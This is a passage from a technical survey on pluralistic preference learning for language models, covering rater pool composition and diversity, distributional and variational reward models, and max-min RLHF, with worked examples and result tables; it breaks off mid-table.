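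The participants talked with 21 language models about topics of their own choosing and rated the answers from 1 to 100. The models' ranking depended on who did the rating. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because rankings varied even between random samples of 100 people. The groups also weren't judging the same answers, since participants wrote their own prompts.

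Kirk's team then tested size and composition separately. They drew random panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the American sample, let each panel choose the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other participants. Larger panels were less likely to choose a model that people in the full sample rated poorly. Composition also mattered, since panels of 100 men chose worse models for the sample as a whole than mixed panels of 100 did.

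Panels of 100 white participants seemed to choose better models for the full sample than mixed panels did, but worse ones for non-white participants. A developer who judged the panels by average satisfaction would have preferred the less varied ones. The panels chose between finished models and didn't train a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how large these effects would be if a reward model were trained on the pooled ratings. It does show that no model was most people's first choice, since even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when it competed with up to three others.

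For the DICES dataset, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) sought equal groups instead of proportional ones. They recruited 123 Americans to fill 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. All of them judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters, so no ethnic group came close to a majority of the 104.

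That looks like the condition Madison wanted, but raters disagreed within every ethnic group rather than voting as blocs. Latino raters agreed with each other most by one measure, and white raters did by two others. Aroyo and colleagues also found that some demographic traits affected safety judgments more than others. If the members of each group are split in the same way, balancing the groups makes the pool more demographically varied without changing the comparisons.

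The DICES raters differed more clearly from Google's in-house safety experts. The experts' label contradicted the majority of the 104 raters on 34% of the conversations. The experts alone considered 30% of the conversations unsafe, and the majority alone considered 4% unsafe, even though a rater's "yes" to any one of 16 safety questions counted as judging the conversation unsafe. With 104 raters, the majority depends little on which individuals the team hired, so adding a thousand more people from the same 12 groups would probably leave most of this gap. The experts also define the company's rating guidelines, so some of the gap may come from company policy rather than better judgment.

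Recruiting in more countries doesn't guarantee more variety either. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people for Meta, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as a wedding toast or travel advice. The answers differed in whether they reflected traditional or secular values, or in whether they put more weight on security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within each country, but the mix of preferences was similar in all five.

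On these two dimensions, adding 12,000 people from four other countries to 3,000 Americans produces a much larger pool with roughly the same views. This is close to adding raters without changing any group's share. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked alike because the prompts were everyday and non-political. The two dimensions come from the World Values Survey, where questions about God, abortion and national pride do separate countries. Drawing raters from five countries may therefore add a variety of views on prompts about abortion, but very little on prompts about wedding toasts.

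For a second part of the project, the team collected the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same countries. They asked a data-labeling company to recruit raters who matched the age, gender, ethnicity and education of people who use generative AI in each country. The company could usually invite the right mix of people, but some groups were less likely to complete the work. In India, 69% of the raters were men. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Raters had to read instructions and write explanations in English, which excluded people who don't speak it.

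Zhang's team ran a second wave of recruitment aimed at the missing groups. It also selected a subset of 2,215 people that is closer to its intended mix of age, gender and ethnicity, which meant leaving out 39% of its raters. Education was the hardest trait to balance, and the subset isn't matched on it.

### More people from one source, or more sources

The difference between recruiting more people and recruiting from more places is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that about half of all users prefer answer A to answer B, and that support for A among the people whom any one source can supply typically differs from this by 10 percentage points. A source could be a crowdwork site, a country or a profession. With $k$ equally large sources that differ independently and $n$ raters in total, the typical error in measuring support for A is roughly

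$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{k}+\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

A pool of 10,000 raters from one source has an error of about 10 points, and expanding it to a million raters from that source would barely reduce the error. A pool of 1,000 raters from 25 sources has an error of about 2.5 points.

The calculation assumes that the sources don't all miss the same people. If all 25 require good English and a fast computer, averaging over them won't recover the views of people who have neither.

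*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares verdicts from two groups of raters. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. On 2,885 of these pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and experts still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of those pairs, counting ties as a verdict, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. The results were similar on MT-Bench, a test for chatbots, where the benchmark's creators and recruited experts judged the same answers. On items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different verdicts 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

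These figures don't show that the sources have different preferences, because two pairs of raters from the same source could also contradict each other. If each rater independently had an 82% chance of choosing the better answer, two unanimous pairs would choose opposite winners about 8.8% of the time, nearly as often as the crowdworkers and experts did. Jha gives no same-source baseline. The two experts disagreed with each other on about half of all comparisons, so individual differences are clearly large. With a hundred raters from each source on every comparison, reversals due to chance would mostly disappear, leaving those due to the source.

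Jha also ranked the six models in each dataset by how often they won. The order was the same whichever source supplied the labels, because many of the differences canceled out. Jha estimates that changing the source would change at least one model's rank in 28% of cases with six models and in 86% with ten.

Some differences between sources might cancel in a reward model too, because it also learns from many comparisons. But if experts and crowdworkers consistently disagree about one kind of prompt, such as medical questions, the choice of source would change the rewards for those prompts. Jha expects reward models to inherit the disagreement, but did not train any to test this.

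Jha used three open-weight language models as judges, and they agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. The cause is unknown. If other AI judges lean the same way, a developer who adds thousands of their comparisons to a pool of crowdworkers gives more weight to views that the crowdworkers' majority already holds, even though the pool may look larger.

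### When the answers are less varied than the raters

Raters can express a preference only if the answers they compare differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues gave the prompts from their survey to 21 language models. Almost all of the English answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. When the team sampled sets of four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that reflected traditional values, so raters who wanted such an answer usually could not choose one.

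To find out how much this matters, the team had GPT-4o act as a rater who always chose the more traditional of two answers. They used these choices to tune a small Llama model with DPO, then measured how often the tuned model's answers were more traditional than the original model's, where 50% means no change.

| Where the compared answers came from | Tuned model more traditional than the original |
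|---|---|
| One model, sampled independently | 48.9% |
| The 21 models in PRISM, sampled independently | 56.3% |
| One model, asked to write four answers with diverse values | 81.2% |

In this experiment, people with traditional values in effect supplied every comparison, but training on ordinary answers barely moved the model toward those values. Even a majority can fail to get what it wants if the answers being compared are too similar. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the last figure partly reflects how GPT-4o classifies values as traditional, but it judged all three versions.

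The Community Alignment dataset uses the approach in the last row. In the first round of each conversation, raters saw three answers written to represent diverse values and one ordinary answer. This makes minority preferences easier to detect, but because the pooled fit follows Borda count, adding answers can also change which of the existing ones wins.

### What the raters are there to do

Why raters' choices should count also affects how many raters a developer needs and from which groups. Coyne distinguishes three roles in which raters can extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of the public.

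In the first role, raters apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Coyne places InstructGPT here because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A few well-trained raters who think like the designers are enough for this role, and a larger pool helps only to get through more work and correct mistakes. Recruiting people with different views would defeat the purpose. Minorities get only as much protection as the designers choose to give them.

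Raters who provide evidence may know something the designers don't. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category because its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. When the evidence concerns facts, the jury theorem supports a larger pool as long as raters are independent and usually right. But raters can make the same mistake about a harm that only the people affected would recognize.

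Suppose one of two answers contains a coded insult. Members of the targeted group always notice it and choose the other answer. Everyone else misses it and, because the insulting answer is livelier, chooses the harmless one only 40% of the time. If the targeted group makes up 10% of the raters, the harmless answer wins 46% of the comparisons. A majority of 101 randomly drawn raters then picks the harmless answer about 21% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 less than 1% of the time. The harmless answer wins reliably in a large pool only if the targeted group supplies more than a sixth of the comparisons. A smaller pool with extra members of that group would therefore do better than a large one that matches the census. This is why Coyne considers diversity more important than proportional representation when raters are looking for harms.

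Raters can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, for example whether a joke is offensive by local standards. The pool then works like an opinion poll and should be representative. Coyne recommends recording the percentage of raters who chose each answer, since a majority verdict would hide the division that the poll is meant to measure. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Adding more raters makes the overall estimate only slightly more precise, but it helps considerably with small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 members in the sample, so the margin of error for that group would be about 22 points.

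In the third role, raters decide because of whom they represent, whether or not they know better than the designers. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". They have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the company agrees to accept their decisions. Neither condition depends on the number of raters, so a million volunteers would not qualify if they were all customers of the same product. Coyne does note, however, that people more readily accept the authority of a representative group than that of one randomly chosen person.

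This role is the closest to Madison's subject and raises his question about majorities again. Coyne notes that outvoted people may have more reason to accept majority rule if they can expect to be in the majority on other issues. With 11 equal groups that each lean independently and at random on every prompt, each group wins about 62% of the time. But a group that always disagrees with the same larger bloc always loses, however many raters the developer adds to both. Coyne therefore leaves open the option of giving minority groups more influence than their numbers alone would give them.

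A developer can undermine a pool by mixing these roles. If it recruits a representative group to give the public a say and then removes raters who disagree with its researchers, the group becomes less representative. Some quality checks avoid this problem. Zhang's team tested attention with prompts that had only one relevant answer, which catches careless raters whatever their values. Aroyo's team treated giving every conversation the same label as one sign of poor work, but that check could also exclude someone who honestly thought all 350 conversations were safe.

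Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for different kinds of questions, which would require different pools. The designers could choose a chatbot's tone according to their taste, knowledgeable raters could check medication doses, and a representative body could decide whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. Someone must then decide how much each set of ratings counts in training, and Coyne leaves open whether the designers, experts or the public should make that decision.

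## Distributional preference learning: keeping disagreement visible

A varied pool can bring a minority's preferences into the data, but a pooled reward model still reduces everyone's preferences to one score per answer. An answer that all raters find mediocre can get the same score as one that half of them love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL) to separate these cases by giving each answer a range of possible scores. The range is narrow when raters value the answer similarly, and wide when something missing from the model's input, such as who is judging, makes a large difference to the score.

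### Two ways to fit a distribution

DPL uses the same anonymous comparisons as a pooled reward model and changes only the output and the loss. In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs two numbers for each answer $a$, a mean $\hat\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma(a)$, which describe a normal distribution of scores. To predict a comparison, DPL imagines drawing one score from each answer's distribution and letting the higher score win. If a rater chose $a$ over $b$, the loss is

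$$-\log\Phi(\Delta/S),\qquad \Delta=\hat\mu(a)-\hat\mu(b),\qquad S^2=\hat\sigma(a)^2+\hat\sigma(b)^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the means, $S$ is the combined spread of the two answers, and $\Phi(v)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $v$. If the means are one point apart, the answer with the higher mean should win 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2.

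The categorical version uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores $u_1<\dots<u_n$. For each answer $a$, the model outputs the probability $p_i(a)$ of each score $u_i$. When a rater chooses $a$ over $b$, the loss is

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i>j}p_i(a)\,p_j(b)+\tfrac12\sum_{i}p_i(a)\,p_i(b)\Big)$$

The first sum is the probability that $a$ draws the higher score, and the second is the probability of a tie, which counts as half a win. This version can put half of an answer's probability on the top score and half on the bottom one, whereas a normal curve always has a single peak.

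To measure how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt a statistic from regression:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}[\hat{\mathcal D}(a)]\big]}$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal D}(a)$ is the fitted distribution for answer $a$, and $\hat\mu(a)$ is its mean. The first term measures how much the means differ between answers, and the second is the average spread within an answer. An $r^2$ of 1 means the text accounts for all the variation in scores. An $r^2$ of 0.6 attributes 40% of the variation to hidden context.

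Because $r^2$ averages over all answers, it can miss a minority that disagrees about only a few of them. Suppose the answers' mean scores have a variance of 1 and each answer's scores have a variance of 0.1, so that $r^2$ is 0.91. If the variance of each answer's scores rises tenfold for 2% of the answers, $r^2$ falls only to 0.89. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore also recommend looking at the individual answers with the widest spreads of scores.

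### Why more data leave the spread in place

The spread of DPL's score distribution describes how much an answer's value varies with hidden context. It differs from the random error in a fitted score, which shrinks with more comparisons, and from the uncertainty that developers estimate by training an ensemble of reward models. If 20% of raters hate an answer, about 20% of its distribution should stay at the low end whether the pool has 40 raters or 40,000.

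The synthetic test of the Borda count theorem also shows how DPL can learn a spread from single choices. Each alternative is a number between 0 and 1. All raters value an alternative below 0.8 at its number. Half of the raters value an alternative of 0.8 or above at twice its number, and the other half value it at zero.

An alternative at 0.9 therefore beats every uncontroversial rival half the time, whether the rival is at 0.1 or at 0.7. Between two uncontroversial alternatives, the higher one always wins. Only a wide distribution can produce a win rate that stays at 50% against such different rivals, and collecting more comparisons doesn't change that pattern. DPL did give the alternatives above 0.8 wide distributions. A standard fit would give the alternative at 1, which has the highest average value, the same score as an uncontroversial one worth 0.45, and that score wouldn't show that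 half the raters love it.

A wide spread doesn't prove that raters disagree with each other, though. DPL also counts a rater's own inconsistency as hidden context, and that widens the distributions too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotation responses carry no signal because the rater had no preference to report.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how little anonymous choices reveal about any one pair of answers. A 50–50 split fits a population of people who each choose at random, one with two firm camps of equal size, and one where nobody has a preference but the interface forces a choice. Asking the same raters again, as in the Pell Grant example, separates the camps from the random choosers. If $D_{\text{diff}}$ is how often two different raters disagree, $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater gives two different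 answers, and $\tau$ is the lasting variation between raters, then

$$D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

If raters split into two equal camps with firm preferences, different raters disagree half the time and no rater contradicts themselves, so the gap between the two rates is 50 percentage points. If everyone chooses at random, raters contradict themselves as often as they disagree with each other, so the gap is zero.

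A "no preference" button can identify people who have no preference, which repeated questions can't do. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions that called for one of three responses from the developer: averaging out noise, personalizing the model, or asking for more information. Anonymous labels alone predicted the right response little better than guessing, and only repeated questions combined with a "no preference" option reliably identified all three. They tested this only on synthetic data built to match their theory. Their theorem covers a single pair, whereas DPL can use patterns across many pairs, but those patterns still don't show which rater made each choice.

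### What happened when two objectives were mixed

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested DPL on HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons from Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant. Raters judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. If a developer trains one reward model on all the comparisons without recording which criterion raters used for each pair, that criterion becomes hidden context.

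Most prompts in the harmlessness part of the original data were meant to provoke bad behavior, so a model could often infer from the prompt which objective applied. To hide the objective better, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. They then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels and the combined set.

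| Training labels | $r^2$, mean-and-variance version | $r^2$, categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without information about which objective applied to which label. But no fixed value of $r^2$ can indicate a mixture, because 0.53 came from a single objective in one version and from two mixed objectives in the other. Some of the difference may arise because the categorical version was trained with a small bonus for spreading probability over more scores.

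The second test used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained one safe answer and one harmful one. The team counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with human raters about which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
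|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, average score | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, 1% quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, average score | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, 1% quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

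The improvement came from scoring each answer by its 1% quantile, the value that about 1% of its distribution falls below, and not from fitting a distribution alone. When the team ranked answers by their mean score, both versions of DPL preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean than the refusal because it was more helpful, but it also had a wider spread because the two objectives disagreed about it. Its low quantile was therefore below the refusal's.

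Low-quantile scoring reduced the categorical version's harmful preferences to 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. The mean-and-variance version had 38, which is close enough to 47 that the difference could be chance. The categorical version was two points less accurate than the standard model on helpfulness, even before the switch to low-quantile scoring.

The experiment mixed two objectives, not two groups of raters. GPT-3.5 supplied half of the labels, each objective had about half of the data, and the objectives conflicted sharply on the test prompts. A real group that makes 5% of the comparisons and disagrees about a few topics would produce a much weaker signal, and the study doesn't show whether DPL would detect it.

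### What low-quantile scoring does for a minority

For a group of raters, a low quantile can work as a veto. Let $Q_\alpha(a)$ be the lowest score at which the cumulative probability reaches $\alpha$:

$$Q_\alpha(a)=\min\{v:\Pr(\text{score of }a\le v)\ge\alpha\}$$

Suppose a categorical model has correctly learned that a group making up a share $s$ of raters gives an answer the lowest possible score. If $s$ is at least $\alpha$, then $Q_\alpha(a)$ is that score, however much everyone else likes the answer. With the 1% quantile, 2% of raters can block an answer that the other 98% love. In the pooled reward model, the same 2% would barely change the answer's score.

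A larger pool can therefore help a minority here in a way that it can't with a pooled fit. The rule doesn't depend on the number of raters, but a group can block an answer only if it is in the data, and small pools often miss small groups. Learning the group's view is still difficult. A typical answer appears in only a few comparisons, so the model has to infer the lowest few percent of the answer's score distribution from choices about similar answers.

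The mean-and-variance version gives a weaker veto. Its 1% quantile is $\hat\mu-2.33\,\hat\sigma$, which depends on the whole distribution. Suppose 95% of raters value an answer at 0.8 and 5% value it at 0, while everyone values a second answer at 0.3. The first answer has a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so its 1% quantile is about 0.35 and it beats the second answer. A categorical model that had learned the same values would give the first answer a 1% quantile of 0, so the second would win.

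Any group that reaches the threshold can also use the veto. If 2% of raters put every favorable answer about vaccines at the bottom, they can block those answers for everyone, including people with weak immune systems who depend on them. Raters who misreport their preferences would need far fewer allies than under Borda count. When every available answer has a few such opponents, the answers all tie at the lowest score and the rule can't choose between them. And if one camp loves answer A and hates B, and the other feels the reverse, a vague refusal that everybody ranks between A and B wins.

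A veto can only exclude answers, so it can't promote one that only a minority needs. In the Pell Grant example, suppose raters make no errors and compare the aid information with many other answers. The low-income 20% always choose it and the other 80% never do. It therefore wins 20% of its comparisons with every other answer, and a categorical model can fit this by putting 20% of the probability on the top score and 80% on the bottom. The 1% quantile is then the lowest score. The 80%, who find the information slightly inconvenient, have blocked it even though including it would raise average utility.

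Scoring by a high quantile would reverse this. At the 90% quantile, the aid information gets the top score because more than a tenth of raters gave it that score. But any other answer that more than a tenth of raters love would also get the top score, including one that demeans everyone else. The developer's choice of quantile determines how large a group must be to block or promote an answer, and no amount of preference data can show what that size should be.

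### What independent draws leave out

DPL's losses treat the two scores in a comparison as independent draws, as if one randomly chosen person valued the first answer and another valued the second, but the same rater judges both. In the synthetic test, for example, half the raters like both of the divisive alternatives at 0.85 and 1, and they all prefer the one at 1. The other half value both at zero and choose at random, so the alternative at 1 wins 75% of the time. If DPL had learned both distributions perfectly, it would predict 62.5%, because in a quarter of its independent draws the alternative at 1 gets a zero and the other gets 1.7.

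So the true distributions don't always give the best fit, and unlimited data can't correct this. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of which theoretical conditions allow DPL to recover the true distribution of people's values.

The fitted distributions also don't record which raters are at the low end, so they can't be used to tell whether the same minority loses every time. Suppose a model answers ten prompts, and each answer has a tenth of its distribution at the lowest score. The ten distributions look the same whether each rater dislikes exactly one answer or the same tenth of the raters dislikes all ten.

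### Tests on real disagreements

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreements between real raters in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where they reported only ties or slight preferences. Standard reward models still gave the two responses in these pairs reward gaps similar to those in pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice.

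The team then trained models that give each answer a distribution of rewards. These models distinguished disputed pairs from undisputed ones better than standard reward models did, raising AUROC by 0.16. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen undisputed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The disagreements that such a model finds may have little to do with minorities. The researchers read samples of disputed pairs and found that answer length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Formatting, taste and ambiguous prompts were also common causes. A developer who looks for the widest spreads may therefore find mostly disagreements about length, with a few about matters that seriously affect one group.

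In *Diffusion Reward Models*, a successor to DPL, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) remove DPL's fixed distribution shapes. They point out that a normal distribution can't represent two separate camps of raters. If half of the raters give an answer 0 and half give it 4, the best-fitting normal curve peaks at 2, a score that nobody gave. Their model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a possible score remains. Repeating this 32 times produces a set of scores that can form any number of clusters.

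They compared these scores with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every answer. For correctness, the new model beat the baseline on that measure but was slightly worse on two others. The new model produced several clusters for 63% of the answers that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those on which raters roughly agreed. They didn't include DPL in this test, and they had trained this version of the model on ratings, which contain more information than comparisons.

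Wang and colleagues also tried a cautious score, the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. Using it to choose the best of several answers improved results on standard benchmarks by less than 0.4 percentage points. On a normal curve, it is at about the 34th percentile, so it is much less cautious than a 1% quantile. If a fifth of raters value an answer at 0 and the rest at 0.8, its cautious score is 0.51, so it still ranks above an answer that everyone values at 0.5.

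Language models that act as judges can also keep disagreement visible. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains such a judge to match the full distribution of human judgments instead of a single correct label. But these studies measure disagreement between individuals, and no published study seems to have tested whether low-quantile scoring protects an actual group of raters whose preferences differ from the majority's.

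### Inferring what kind of rater is choosing

If a developer knows which comparisons came from the same person, a model can learn more than the spread. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each rater a hidden list of numbers $z$ that describes their tastes. A network called an encoder reads a few of the rater's comparisons, $D_h$, and estimates a distribution $q(z\mid D_h)$ over the possible lists. The reward $r(x,y,z)$ then depends on $z$ as well as the text. Training maximizes the average over raters of

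$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first part rewards accurate predictions of the rater's choices. The second keeps the estimate near a fixed starting distribution $p(z)$ unless the comparisons provide enough evidence to move it. This second part is separate from the KL penalty on the tuned language model. Because the same $z$ applies to both answers in a comparison, their scores are no longer independent draws.

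A few comparisons can be enough to identify someone's type. As a simplified example, suppose 80% of people like concise answers and 20% like detailed ones, and each person picks their preferred kind 90% of the time. After someone chooses a detailed answer once, the chance that they belong to the minority rises from 20% to 69%. After three such choices in a row, it is over 99%. But this only works if the comparisons involve something on which the types differ. A model can't learn whether someone needs financial aid from their choices between long and short answers.

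Poddar and colleagues report accuracy gains of 10% to 25% over existing methods, including DPL, in language tasks with conflicting preferences, though *Diverging Preferences* notes that the disagreements in those datasets were simulated. Their method learns from comparisons, which don't show how large one person's rewards should be relative to another's. Users with larger fitted rewards could therefore dominate when a developer trains one language model on everyone's rewards. Poddar's team limits this by putting all rewards on a bounded scale.

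Later work changes what the model must know about raters. *MiCRo* (2025) does without a set of comparisons from each person and assumes that every comparison comes from one of $K$ hidden groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w)-r_k(x,y_l)\big)$$

The weights $w_k(x)$ depend on the prompt. With anonymous data, the groups the model finds depend partly on its assumed form, and if $K$ is too small, a small minority may be absorbed into a larger group. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead infers each person's rewards from a reference set of their own comparisons. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts the hidden-vector approach to federated learning, in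 which people's data can stay on their own devices.

If 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other, a model that chooses without information about the user can satisfy at most 80% of them, while a model with access to each person's preference can satisfy everyone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* distinguishes between predicting new choices by raters in the training data and predicting the choices of people outside it. Most minority users will be outside it. A larger rater pool helps them because it is more likely to include somebody with similar preferences.

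Personalization does little for new users who have made no comparisons, because the model can only start from what is typical of its raters. It also doesn't help when everyone must get the same answer, as with a public notice or a chatbot that doesn't keep track of its users. Liu and colleagues consider it a central problem for statisticians to decide whether to estimate average utility, the utility of a subgroup or an individual, or a compromise that is robust to disagreement.

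## Training for the worst-served group

When everyone must get the same answer, a developer can judge a model by how well it serves the group it serves worst. Max-min training is meant to serve that group as well as possible. The objective does not weight groups by their share of the comparisons, so a group with 2% of the raters can count as much as the other 98%.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose max-min training in MaxMin-RLHF as a remedy for the losses that, as they prove, a pooled reward model imposes on distinctive groups. They take the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which tells a society to raise the utility of its worst-off member as far as it can. With a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$, the objective is

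$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL penalty is the same for every group, so the group with the lowest average reward determines the result.

### From repeated choices to a tuned model

The method needs to know which comparisons came from the same rater, but not which group the rater belongs to. It starts with one reward model for each presumed group and alternates between two steps. In the first, it assigns each rater $h$ to the group whose model best explains all of that rater's choices $D_h$ together:

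$$u(h)=\arg\max_{u}\prod_{i\in D_h}\sigma\big(r_u(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_u(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

Suppose a rater has made three choices. One model gave those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the other gave them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.50 and 0.07, so the rater joins the first model's group. In the second step, the method refits each group's reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, using only comparisons from the raters assigned to that group. Better models lead to better assignments, and the two steps repeat until the groups and models stabilize. This is a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit models with hidden categories.

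The method then trains the language model in rounds. In each round, it estimates the average reward that the current model earns from each group's reward model and finds the group with the lowest average. It then updates the language model to increase that group's reward minus the KL penalty. If that group's average rises above another group's, the next update uses the group that is now lowest.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested max-min training on the GPT-2 movie reviews. Pooled training had ignored the preference for short reviews, which made up 20% of the data, but max-min training produced reviews that were both short and positive. Compromise was easy here because each group was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted.

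The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the same three pairs of simulated groups as the tests of pooled training at different ratios. The training data came from 60 simulated raters, half from each group, and after four rounds the method had correctly sorted all of them by group. The table gives the tuned model's win rates against the untuned model, with GPT-4 again as the judge.

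| Groups (first / second) | Max-min | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a schoolchild / for a PhD student | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / very informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly and funny / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

In the last row, the second group does 10.6 points better under max-min training than under pooled training at 10:1. But the max-min rewards came from an even split of raters, so this gap reflects both the objective and better data. Max-min training leads the pooled model trained at 1:1 by 2.9 points for that group and by 0.8 to 8 points across all six. With 50 prompts per test, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so any one of these leads could be chance, though all six favor max-min training. The experiment also doesn't show whether the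 method would have found or served a group with only a tenth of the raters.

### Where each group's scale starts

Max-min training has to compare rewards across groups, but raters' choices between answers don't show how to make that comparison. Suppose the fitted rewards for two answers are as follows.

| Answer | Majority | Minority | Minority, with 1 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

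With the original rewards, the worst-served group gets 0 from X and 0.5 from Y, so max-min picks Y. Adding 1 to the minority's rewards changes the choice to X, because the worst-served group then gets 1 from X and 0.6 from Y. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that minority raters choose Y over X 62% of the time in both cases, so no number of comparisons could show which set of rewards is right.

A language model can also give each answer some of the time. If it gives X with probability $p$, and $c$ is the constant added to the minority's rewards, the majority gets $0.6+0.4p$ on average and the minority gets $0.5+c-0.5p$. Ignoring the KL penalty, the max-min solution for $c$ between 0.1 and 1 is

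$$p=\frac{c-0.1}{0.9}$$

An arbitrary constant can therefore move the model anywhere from always giving Y to always giving X.

Chakraborty and colleagues compare the groups' raw rewards and don't describe any step that gives them a common zero point. A reward model's last layer often adds a constant to every score, and this constant doesn't affect how well the model fits the comparisons it is trained on. The group that training treats as worst served could therefore depend partly on how the developer initialized the reward models.

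One solution is to give every group a common reference point. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume an "outside option" worth zero to every user. They want to estimate average utility, but a developer could also use a reference point in max-min training, for example by measuring each group's gain over a refusal. Adding 1 to all of a group's rewards would then leave its gain unchanged, because its reward for the refusal would also rise by 1.

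A refusal may not be equally bad for everyone. People who urgently need an answer lose the most from a refusal, so almost any answer counts as a large gain for them. Max-min training would then treat them as well served and optimize for another group.

A developer could instead measure how far each group's reward falls below the reward for its favorite answer, or how much it improves over the starting model. Adding a constant to a group's rewards changes neither measure. Here is how each choice of zero affects the example, again ignoring the KL penalty and assuming the starting model gives X and Y equally often.

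| How rewards are measured | How often the tuned model gives X |
|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0% |
| Original rewards, with 1 added for the minority | 100% |
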